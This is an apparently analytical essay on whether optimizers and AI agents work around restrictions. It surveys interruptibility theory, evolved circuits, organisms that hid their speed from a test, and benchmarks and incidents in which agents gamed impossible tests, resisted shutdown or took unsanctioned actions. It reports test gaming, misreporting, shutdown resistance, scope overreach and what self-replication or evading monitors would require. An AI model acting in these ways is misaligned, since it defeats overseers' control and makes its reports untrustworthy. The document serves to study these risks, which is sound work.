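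It also helps to prevent the agent from removing the constraint. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers build override mechanisms outside an agent's reasoning loop, as privileges of the surrounding system, so that the agent can't tamper with them. This works only if the separation is real. If an off switch runs as a separate program, the agent can still disable it if it can stop that program. The same guidance describes milder interventions that people can use before ending an agent's work completely, from slowing it down to pausing or isolating it. As the worked example shows, an agent that expects a short pause has less to gain by resisting than one that expects to lose the whole task.

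A system with a weak search may also miss the winning option. If the headline system only compares ten headlines, it won't discover that it could edit the file. Its estimate of *p* may also be wrong. A system that underestimates its chances will leave a ban in place that it could easily remove, while an overconfident one will try to remove a ban that it can't and may do damage in the attempt.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that strong optimization will normally produce resistance to control. Control mechanisms block some actions that would have scored well, so optimization favours systems that resist them. Developers can't just add "don't resist" to the objective, because nobody knows how to define resistance precisely enough, and even with a precise definition, training wouldn't reliably produce a model that satisfied it. The paper gives three reasons why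 trained models fall short of their objectives: the model may be unable to represent the best solution, it has learned from limited data, and training stops before it finds the best available settings.

These shortcomings also weaken their prediction. If training doesn't reliably produce whatever scores best, a trained model won't necessarily resist just because resistance would score best. Maier and colleagues can answer that the danger grows as developers optimize harder, which is why they want a limit on optimization. They acknowledge that some critics, including David Thorstad, dispute whether instrumental goals such as self-preservation are inevitable. Their argument gives a reason to expect more resistance from more strongly optimized systems, but it doesn't establish at what level of optimization resistance would appear.

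### Learning methods that ignore interference

A system that learns from reward does not necessarily learn to avoid restrictions. Orseau and Armstrong imagine a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. The robot now has more reason to stay inside, although its owners still want it to fetch the boxes and never meant the shutdowns to be part of the task.

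"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines an agent as safely interruptible if, however often people have interrupted it, it learns to act as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. In the paper's formal model, an interruption makes the agent temporarily follow a different policy, such as stepping back from a cliff. The chance that an interruption takes effect starts below one, so that the agent can explore, and rises towards one over time.

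A small example shows how an agent can fail this test. An agent starts in a first room, where it can stay and earn 0.9 at each step, or move to a second room, earning 1 for the move and 1 for each step it stays there. A reward one step later counts for half as much. Without interruptions, moving is better, because it is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, while staying in the first room is worth 1.8. But in the second room, an interruption can send the agent back to the first for no reward. If this happens at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that takes the interruptions into account stays in the first room, where nobody will interrupt it. It has learned to avoid the place where people can control it, without attacking anything.

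Whether a real agent learns this depends on how its algorithm estimates future reward. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, keeps an estimate of the long-run reward from each action in each situation. After each step, it updates the estimate using the reward it received plus the estimated value of the best action available next. Another method, Sarsa, uses the value of the action that actually comes next. When a person forces a bad action on the agent, Sarsa therefore lowers its estimate for the step that led to the interruption, while Q-learning updates as if the agent had been free to choose. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not, though Sarsa can be fixed by having it use the action it would have chosen instead of the one the person imposed. They also prove that an idealised agent, one that learns to act optimally in any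 deterministic environment a computer could simulate, can be safely interruptible in a somewhat weaker sense, so great intelligence does not by itself make an agent resist interruption.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this to any situation in which the action carried out can differ from the one the agent chose, including bans, human overrides and damaged motors. The paper uses the standard mathematical model of a decision problem, which has states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to another. It adds a rule that gives the probability of each action being carried out, given the agent's policy. An agent could respond to interference by steering towards situations where it is less constrained, for instance by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. It could also change its behaviour to avoid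 triggering the constraint, for instance by looking honest during inspections.

"How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified" shows that Q-learning learns to avoid neither future interference nor interference with its present action. Even when it trains under interference, it settles on the policy that would be best without any. Virtual Sarsa, which learns from the actions it would have chosen, does the same. Empirical Sarsa learns from the actions that were carried out, so it takes future interference into account but ignores interference with its present action. Evolution strategies try many policies and keep those that earn the most reward, however they earn it, so they can learn to avoid both kinds of interference.

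In one experiment, an agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. Cheating in the simulation earns 1 and honest work earns 0, while in the real task cheating earns 3 and honest work earns 2. Before the agent acts in the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the agent cheats there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times and got the same policy every time. They also tested the algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent before it reaches its goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves then become random.

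| Algorithm | Task it chooses | Conduct in simulation | Conduct in reality | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Cheats | Tries to cheat, and the supervisor aborts | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Cheats | Tries to cheat, and the supervisor aborts | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Cheats | Would try to cheat | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Works honestly | Cheats | Yes | No |

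The evolution strategy found the policy that gets the most reward, which is to behave well in the simulation and cheat in reality. Q-learning got far less reward because the supervisor caught it cheating every time. Langlois and Everitt still think Q-learning is arguably preferable, because its open cheating shows the supervisor that the rewards are faulty.

An algorithm that ignores interference with its actions will also ignore damage to itself, such as the effect of the whisky, so none of the four algorithms both left the off switch alone and avoided the whisky. Designers can sometimes get both behaviors by choosing which changes the algorithm treats as interference and which it treats as facts about the world.

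This model of interference remains in use. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a paper about drones, treats research on modified actions as the closest formal account of the interruptions it studies. But the results don't carry over easily to language-model agents. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which include the policy-gradient methods developers commonly use to train language models, could be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested only one policy-search method, the evolution strategy, and it learned to defeat the supervisor.

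Interruptibility also concerns only what a system learns from being interrupted. Eliezer Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Interruptibility* states that an agent "must not learn to avoid future interruptions". A language-model agent can read about a restriction in its instructions or in an error message and work out the consequences without ever having been interrupted. A training method that ignored interruptions would not prevent this.

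The tendency described in the third premise therefore depends on several conditions. A system will try to remove a restriction only if it has access to it, finds a way to remove it, and expects to gain more than it would lose by trying. Its objective and training must also not lead it to leave the restriction alone. A command line often gives a language-model agent access to the restriction, but it doesn't determine whether the other conditions hold.

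## Optimizers that used a different medium from the one intended

A system can have access to things its designers never thought of, so some versions of the argument against the tool view add that a restricted optimizer may find another substrate, meaning the physical or software medium in which a process runs. Finding another substrate could mean that a circuit uses physical effects its designer had ignored, that a neural network does the same job with different internal parts, or that a program moves to other computers. The best-known example, a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved in the 1990s, is evidence only about unexpected physical effects.

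### Circuits that used unplanned physics

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on breeding, to design a circuit that tells apart two tones, at 1 and 10 kilohertz. The circuit used 100 cells of a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small cells that software can rewire. A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell computed and which neighbours it took signals from. The circuit had to hold its output at 5 volts for one tone and at zero for the other. Engineers would normally time the tones with a clock or components outside the chip, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell reacts in a few billionths of a second, and one cycle of the tones lasts around 100,000 times longer. Many people thought the task was impossible.

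The search began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip, fed the chip five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the string by the difference between the chip's average output voltages for the two tones. The best string went unchanged into the next generation. The program bred the other 49 mostly from high-scoring parents and changed an average of 2.7 bits in each. No string in the first generation could do the task at all, and after 220 generations the best circuit was still more or less copying its input to its output. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

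Thompson then froze cells at fixed values to find out which ones mattered. He could freeze all but 32 without affecting the circuit's behaviour. Some of those 32 had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he froze them. He suggested they might act through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

Some later accounts are more dramatic than Thompson's. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, presents electromagnetic coupling as the explanation and reports that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory. Thompson found that it worked perfectly across the 10°C range it had been exposed to during evolution, and made occasional errors when he warmed the chip with a 60-watt bulb or cooled it by opening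 the windows on a breezy evening.

The circuit stayed within Thompson's restrictions, which ruled out clocks and outside components. Engineers treat the cells as logic gates that output 0 or 1, but Thompson selected for a difference in voltage without regard to this convention, so designs that ignored it could win. He had hoped for something like this because he wanted to see what evolution would do without the rules that make circuits easy for people to design.

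The finished circuit was also inert. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and the circuit did not adjust. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new position, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The optimizer was the genetic algorithm, which compared strings of bits and had no goal of finding a new medium. Some of those strings happened to produce circuits that used unplanned physics.

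*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a stranger case. Layzell wanted to evolve a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls regularly. Oscillators normally get their timing from a capacitor, but he supplied only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so rewarding only oscillation gave evolution nothing to select. He therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

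Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They were apparently amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and these signals stayed regular enough during the two milliseconds of measurement to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. Layzell had restricted the components, but his score did not distinguish between generating a signal and receiving one. Some of the working oscillators also depended on their surroundings, and stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

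Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because its programmers would have had to include radio waves in it. But simulations have bugs, which also produce unplanned effects. Lehman and colleagues report that some of the swimming creatures Karl Sims evolved in simulation twitched small body parts very fast. The simulator's approximations were inaccurate at such speeds, and the errors pushed the creatures through the water.

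Evolution finds such effects only if a partial version already improves the score. Thompson's earlier attempts failed; they scored circuits only on whether the output was above or below a threshold. A system that plans can work towards an option that doesn't improve the score until the last step, so these experiments may understate what such a system could find.

Another case in the same collection, involving a robot arm, is closer to the earlier example of an editor who bans a headline. Researchers ran a search for ways to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They then disabled the arm's gripper, so that it could no longer open and close under its own power, and ran the search again, expecting the arm to push the box around clumsily. Instead, the search found ways to strike the box at an angle that forced the gripper's fingers apart and left them holding it. Lehman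 and colleagues observe that this in effect re-enabled the gripper.

### Organisms that hid their speed in a test

Selection can also get around a restriction without changing the medium. Caltech describes digital organisms as self-replicating computer programs that compete for processor time. Charles Ofria, who studied how such organisms cope with high mutation rates, wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

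Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test environment's inputs, which were always the same. He made the test inputs vary as they did in the normal environment, which helped, but the rates kept rising. The organisms could speed up their replication by performing certain tasks, and they now performed these tasks only some of the time, at random. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow in the test, and if it survived, it could replicate faster afterwards.

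Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and deleting any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors. This selected for organisms that were actually slow, whereas his earlier attempts had selected for ones that only appeared slow in the test. Langlois and Everitt's evolution strategy had similarly learned to behave as intended in simulation and cheat in reality.

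Neither the circuits nor the organisms had any internal representation of a goal or a restriction. Each generation contained random variants, and the ones that scored well or survived the test left more descendants. Selection alone can therefore produce behaviour that looks like evasion. This matters for AI because training a model and choosing among competing products are also forms of selection.

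### Changes inside a model

The research group Groundless has published an account of what it calls substrate-flexible risk, under the name MoSSAIC (Management of Substrate-Specific AI Capabilities). Matt Farr and his colleagues direct it mainly at interpretability research, which tries to explain and predict a model's behaviour from its internal structure. They use "substrate" broadly, for both the method a system uses and the machinery that carries it out. A cash register, for example, could add prices in base ten or in binary, and with gears or with chips. They worry that a safety check designed for one substrate will stop working when the substrate changes.

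In several of the scenarios, people change the medium. Suppose researchers build a probe that detects goals inside a model, and developers then put the model into scaffolding with an external memory. The goal is now stored in a file of notes, so the probe misses it even though the model has not evaded anything.

Another scenario, a thought experiment called deep deceptiveness, is closer to the claim about optimizers. Developers train a system so that any thought leading towards deception is cut short. The system restates its problem in abstract terms, solves the abstract version, and so arrives at a deceptive plan without having any of the thoughts that its training suppresses. MoSSAIC, which Groundless presents as a conceptual analysis, connects existing results on obfuscation (where a model's internal activity stops showing what a monitor is meant to detect) with pessimistic scenarios from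 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. The evidence from Ofria's organisms makes part of deep deceptiveness plausible, since training a model until it no longer triggers a monitor rewards any way of not triggering it. The idea that a model would reorganise its own thinking to protect a goal is conjecture.

Experiments on damaged language models have found what looks like reorganisation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when a single attention layer, which carries information between the words of a text, was disabled, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation for smaller components in several models, but described it as imperfect and noisy. Nobody retrained the models in between, so the damage might seem to trigger a search for another route to the answer.

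Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing is looking for anything. Certain components push against the model's main signal all the time, and when researchers remove the signal, the push goes with it. They describe a component's contribution to the answer as

contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the main signal, which is 1 in the normal model, 0 when researchers remove the signal and −1 when they reverse it. γ measures how strongly the component is coupled to the signal, and "own" is what the component contributes without the signal. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the component contributes −2 in the normal model and +1 when the signal is removed. Own and γ are the same in both cases, even though the component appears to compensate for the missing signal.

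To test this, Ahmad and colleagues gradually varied the signal's strength while four models judged whether statements were true. The components' contributions changed roughly linearly with the signal, whereas a backup that switched on after damage would have stayed flat until the signal fell below some level. Of the 81 components the signal could reach, 68 were reliably coupled to it, and 52 of those pushed against it. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths fairly well. The experiment covered one simple task and mostly models of modest size, so other kinds of self-repair may exist. But on this evidence, compensation inside a model with fixed weights is more like opposing components pushing back less as the signal weakens than like a search.

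Retraining can reorganise a model. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained small language models to pick out names in text, then deleted the half of each model's neurons most strongly associated with place names. One model, DistilBERT, fell from 0.937 to 0.034 on recognising names, where 1 is a perfect score, and recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the training data. The concept had moved to earlier layers, often to neurons that had previously responded to similar concepts. Retraining repaired the model, much as further evolution repaired Thompson's circuit after it was moved. A developer who removes a dangerous ability from a model therefore needs to check for it again after any later training.

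### Other computers

The evolved circuits are a poor guide to whether an AI system could move to other hardware. Thompson's design took up 225 bytes, and the radio signals that Layzell's circuits received were already in the room. A language model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Storing each weight in four bits reduces this to 500 gigabytes, which is still far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. To run at a useful speed, the model needs many specialised chips with fast connections between them, and software that divides up the work. The chips need power and cooling, and somebody has to own or rent them.

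To run elsewhere without its developer's consent, a model would need access to its own weights, a way to send them out, suitable machines to receive them and a means of paying for those machines for as long as it used them. It would also have to avoid the attention of the machines' owners. Researchers have tested AI models on some of the abilities that self-replication would require, but the UK AI Security Institute has cautioned that success in simplified tests does not show that a model could replicate itself under real-world conditions.

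These obstacles are smaller for smaller models. DistilBERT has only 66 million weights and would fit on a phone. An agent might not need to move its model at all, since it could start a copy of its scaffolding on a rented machine and keep calling the same model over the internet. The developer could then stop it by cutting off its access to the model, if someone noticed which account it was using.

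## What AI agents do when the permitted route is blocked

Researchers can test the third premise directly by giving an AI agent a task, blocking the permitted way to complete it and recording what the agent does. The agent might report the problem and stop, find another permitted way, or break a rule. If the premise is true, some agents will break a rule when doing so scores better than the alternatives. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where software can check whether an agent has reached its goal. When the permitted way is blocked, agents often turn to specification gaming, which means meeting the literal terms of a task or scoring rule while defeating its purpose. Most of the studies call this cheating or reward hacking.

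### Tests that no correct program can pass

Programmers check code with tests, which run the code and compare its results with the expected ones. A test of a program that doubles numbers might give it 2 and expect 4. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed such tests so that they contradicted the written specification, for example by expecting 5 instead. An agent can then pass only by departing from the specification, so every pass can be counted as a violation without case-by-case judgment.

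The researchers used 103 hard, self-contained problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which involve repairing real open-source programs with many files. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote two altered versions of each task's tests. The "one-off" version changed one expected value. The "conflicting" version added a check that contradicted an existing one, so that, for example, doubling 2 had to give both 4 and 5. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded altered tests that still passed with the original repair or with no repair.

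The agents could read and edit the tests, but they were instructed not to edit them, and to stop and explain the problem if a test contradicted the specification. After a failed submission, they learned which tests had failed and could try again, up to ten times.

On the one-off repair tasks, GPT-5 passed the impossible tests 76% of the time, compared with 70% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 39% for OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off short problems. More capable models generally gamed the tests more, although the newer Claude models did so less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

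On the conflicting repair tasks, Claude models mostly edited the tests, despite the ban. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that recognised the input from the faulty test and returned whatever the test expected. This is a nearest unblocked strategy, because it complies with the ban on editing tests but still defeats the purpose of the task.

The researchers also tried making the tests read-only and undoing any edits before scoring. Agents still gamed the tests in other ways, but the change worked especially well on Claude Opus 4.1, which had relied on editing and often failed to find another method. Hiding the tests cut the rate of gaming to nearly zero, but it also made the agents worse at the original, solvable tasks.

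These rates are approximate. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that the benchmark's alterations broke the test files in 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting repair tasks, for example by leaving files that would not compile. The benchmark also counts only a pass as gaming, so an agent that tries to game a test and fails looks the same as one that obeyed.

### Newer models on the same kind of test

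In late 2026, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) repeated the experiment on newer models. It set 20 small tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the task's specification. One task was to recognise palindromes while ignoring capitals and punctuation, but a test required the program to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". GPT-5.6 Sol gamed the tests in 86% of episodes, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69%, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none.

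The three models that gamed the tests rarely misunderstood them. They recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of cases but clearly reported it in only 27%. Asking them beforehand would not have helped much either, since GPT-5.6 Sol never endorsed a shortcut when it answered questions about workplace dilemmas earlier in the study.

A model that never games one set of tests may still game another. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three Claude models on the altered LiveCodeBench problems. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had never gamed Ozer and Nti's tests, passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%). Claude Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%.

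In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave similar problems to GPT-5.6 Luna agents, and 7% of the agents gamed the faulty test when working alone. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that another agent's workaround had been accepted.

### What a change of instructions did

In all four studies, a small change to the instructions could change the results a great deal.

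| Study | System and tasks | Change | Gaming without it | Gaming with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5, short problems | Strictest instructions in place of looser ones | 92% | 1% |
| Zhong and colleagues | o3, short problems | The same | Over 85% | 33% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5, repairs | The same | 66% | 54% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1, repairs | The same | 55% | 50% |
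| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5, repairs | A way to stop and call for a person | 54% | 9% |
| Zhong and colleagues | o3, repairs | The same | 49% | 12% |
| Ghosh | Claude Sonnet 5.5, short problems | A sentence forbidding special cases for tests | 37% | 2% |
| Ozer and Nti | Seven models, small tasks | A sentence giving the specification priority | 0% to 100%, depending on the model | 0% |
| Vaid | GPT-5.6 Luna, short problems | A sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 6% | 44% |

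The loosest instructions that Zhong and colleagues tried asked for code that followed the specification and passed all the tests. No code could do both, so the agent had to disobey half of the request. This conflict doesn't fully account for the high rates of gaming, because GPT-5 and o3 still gamed the tests more than 85% of the time when the instructions asked only for code that followed the specification.

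Strict instructions made much less difference on the larger repair tasks, where agents had a fuller set of software tools. Zhong and colleagues suspect that models are more inclined to game tests when they have a fuller set because most of their later training uses such tools.

Giving agents a way to end the run helped more. In the main experiment, the instructions told agents to stop if they found a contradiction, but the software kept prompting them to try again. In another version, agents could end the run by requesting human intervention. GPT-5 and o3 then usually stopped gaming the tests, but the option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The editor in the earlier worked example could similarly protect her ban by making the permitted headline more attractive.

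The sentence Vaid added had the opposite effect because it told agents that passing the tests was what counted. Ozer and Nti's basic instructions included a similar statement, which may partly explain the high rates they found.

### Three estimates for one model

These researchers blocked the honest route on purpose, but METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found systems gaming tasks that people can complete honestly. METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate.

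In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which differ in how they treat attempts that gamed the task. METR counted an attempt as gaming if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method that the task had ruled out. If these attempts count as failures, which is METR's usual rule, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If METR discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If they count as successes, it is more than 270 hours.

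The rule for counting gamed attempts can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves four legitimately, games four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if gaming counts as failure, which is the usual rule, 80% if gaming counts as success, and 67% (four out of six) if the gamed attempts are excluded. Its time horizon therefore appears to be less than 20 hours under the usual rule and more than 20 hours under the other two.

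METR wanted to know how long a task the model could complete honestly, which can't be determined from attempts that the model gamed, however METR scores them. Counting those attempts as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved the tasks in the intended way, while counting them as successes may overstate its abilities. Discarding them, though it seems fairer, left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, presumably because every attempt at them had involved gaming. The highest estimate is also far above the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

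For these reasons METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of other leading models. It had detected more gaming by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, though it thinks its prompts and task wording can affect how often models do this.

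It isn't clear whether the problem is getting worse. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that violations on five sets of agent tasks generally increased from one model release to the next, until the trend reversed with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. But *CheatBench* (2026), from the same month, found that current leading models still had a high propensity to cheat. METR had warned in June that much better behaviour in future models might mean they had learned to avoid detection.

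Violations are hard to count when a task can be solved honestly. In *ProgramBench* (2026), agents with internet access were told to rebuild existing programs from scratch without cheating. Nine AI judges, voting by majority, flagged cheating in 20% to 36% of the tasks attempted by the three stronger models, mostly because the agents had looked up the source code. But the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks.

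### Shutdown and the unfinished task

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of AI agents, found that several leading models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda proposed that the models had received conflicting instructions, a simpler explanation than a desire to survive.

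In a similar test, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through a series of maths problems and had to submit all its answers at the end. After requesting the third problem, the model received a notice that its next request would shut it down. If it complied with the shutdown, it could not complete the task that the same user had set. Researchers ran each version of the test 1,000 times.

| What the model knew | Complied immediately |
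|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the notice arrived | 7% |
| It might receive a shutdown notice and must comply | 84% |
| The shutdown instruction took precedence over all others | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown would come only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

The test counted any action other than immediately requesting the next problem as non-compliance, so the 93% in the first row includes harmless actions, such as trying to submit the answers early. When the model had seen the shutdown instruction in advance and still did something else, its reasoning always mentioned completing the task or saving its work. In 89% of those episodes, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge.

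OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also each complied in all 500 runs when given the instructions that prioritized shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the test provided little evidence of a wish to survive, though it did not rule one out. They were more concerned about accidents from unclear instructions than about models pursuing their own aims.

Palisade's results were less reassuring. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade tried increasingly forceful instructions, the strongest of which gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced the resistance but did not end it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials of thirteen models, adds that models were less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than in the user's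 message. Google DeepMind's researchers found Palisade's wording less effective than their own in their test, and took this as further evidence that models are very sensitive to the wording of instructions.

In response to Rajamanoharan and Nanda, one reader objected that avoiding shutdown is an instrumental goal, something a system pursues because it helps with almost any other goal. On this view, the models recognised that staying on would help but gave more weight to an explicit instruction about shutdown. People can't write such an instruction in advance for every harmful shortcut.

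One author replied that a model might resist shutdown because shutdown would stop it from finishing its current task, or because it had learned through training to preserve itself whatever it was doing. The author said the first tendency was enough to explain the results. The reader answered that both involve the same reasoning, and that a system that thought harder would apply it to more tasks.

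The third premise requires only the tendency that the author accepted. The shutdown blocked the task, and the model sometimes looked for a way to finish anyway. "Ambiguity" seems too mild a word for Palisade's milder instruction, which was to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". But the models always complied in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's test, which shows that a restriction can hold if the system treats it as more important than the task.

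### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation gained access to the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scoring worked. Later that month, in cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) with some of the developers' safeguards switched off, agents took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes these actions to persistent pursuit of a hard task, faulty prompts and unstated limits.

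### Why the systems did it

One explanation is that models learn in training to pass tests by whatever means work. Gui (2026) argues in *Coding or Cheating?* that models pick up these shortcuts in training environments that accidentally leak the answers, and that the behaviour is not a sign of intelligence. Gui found that attempts to obtain the answer were concentrated on the hardest problems. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite pattern in ImpossibleBench, with more gaming on the impossible versions of easier tasks. These findings may be compatible. Gui's tasks had honest solutions, which models could miss only because the tasks were hard. The ImpossibleBench tasks had no honest solution at any level of difficulty, and a shortcut may be easier to write for an easier task.

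Ghosh's records give this explanation some support. In 16 of 55 cases, the agent wrote a special case for the faulty test before running any tests, and a longer run of failures did not make gaming more likely. This looks more like habit than a search that breaks rules only after other options fail. But the agents could read the tests beforehand, so a system that planned ahead might have done the same.

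Unclear instructions also explain much of this behaviour, since adding a single sentence can change it. The models in Ozer and Nti's study usually recognised the conflict but had not been told which side should take priority. When the instructions made that clear, all seven models followed the specification. Yet GPT-5 still gamed more than half of the conflicting repair tasks under the strictest instructions. METR also found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks but joined in anyway.

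Misconfigured environments contributed to both incidents. Many of OpenAI's agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, which the evaluation's designers had not realised. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits. These agents were in much the same position as those in ImpossibleBench, though by accident. But AISI reports that agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

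The remaining explanation, which is closest to the third premise, is that the agents were pursuing a goal and tried to get past whatever blocked it. Ozer and Nti compare this with a pattern the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1938, in which people keep a socially approved goal but use illegitimate means when the legitimate ones are blocked. They don't claim that models feel frustration or temptation. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that telling models they had failed repeatedly or might be shut down had no clear effect on gaming.

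More than one of these explanations can apply to the same case. Training may give a model a general tendency to get tasks done, a faulty environment may close the permitted route, and unclear instructions may make a forbidden one look acceptable. The explanations imply different remedies. If the cause is a habit of gaming tests, developers can repair their training environments, and the habit may not carry over to other kinds of obstacle. If the cause is unclear scope, better instructions should be enough. If systems have a more general tendency to work around obstacles to their goals, each new restriction may lead to a new workaround, including in settings very unlike a programming test.

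Learned shortcuts and unclear instructions seem enough to explain most of the programming results. The two incidents are harder to explain that way, because the agents kept working through many steps far from the original task, and because AISI's solvable runs rule out a broken task as the whole cause. Nobody has yet traced the behaviour to particular features of the models' training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the motives behind them and how those motives arose.

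### What the rates mean for ordinary use

Most of AISI's runs went as intended. Five of the seven models took no unsanctioned actions in any run. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. In the programming tests, the share of runs with no recorded violation ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and the instructions.

None of these figures measures how often agents break rules in everyday work. ImpossibleBench and the studies modelled on it used tasks that nobody could complete honestly, and AISI set its agents a hard cybersecurity challenge. The everyday rate depends partly on how often the permitted route is blocked. If that happened in one task out of 200, and an agent broke a rule in half of those cases, it would break a rule in one task out of 400, or 2,500 times in a million tasks. But nobody has measured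 how often routes are blocked in ordinary work, and agents may also break rules when a permitted route is open but difficult, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests.

The test conditions could also bias the rates in either direction. AISI had switched off safeguards present in the public versions of the models, and models may behave differently when a task looks like a test. But few users write instructions as careful as the strictest ones in ImpossibleBench, and a user who tells an agent to "just get the tests passing" repeats the mistake in the sentence that raised the rate in Vaid's experiment from 6% to 44%.

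## Autonomy and evolution

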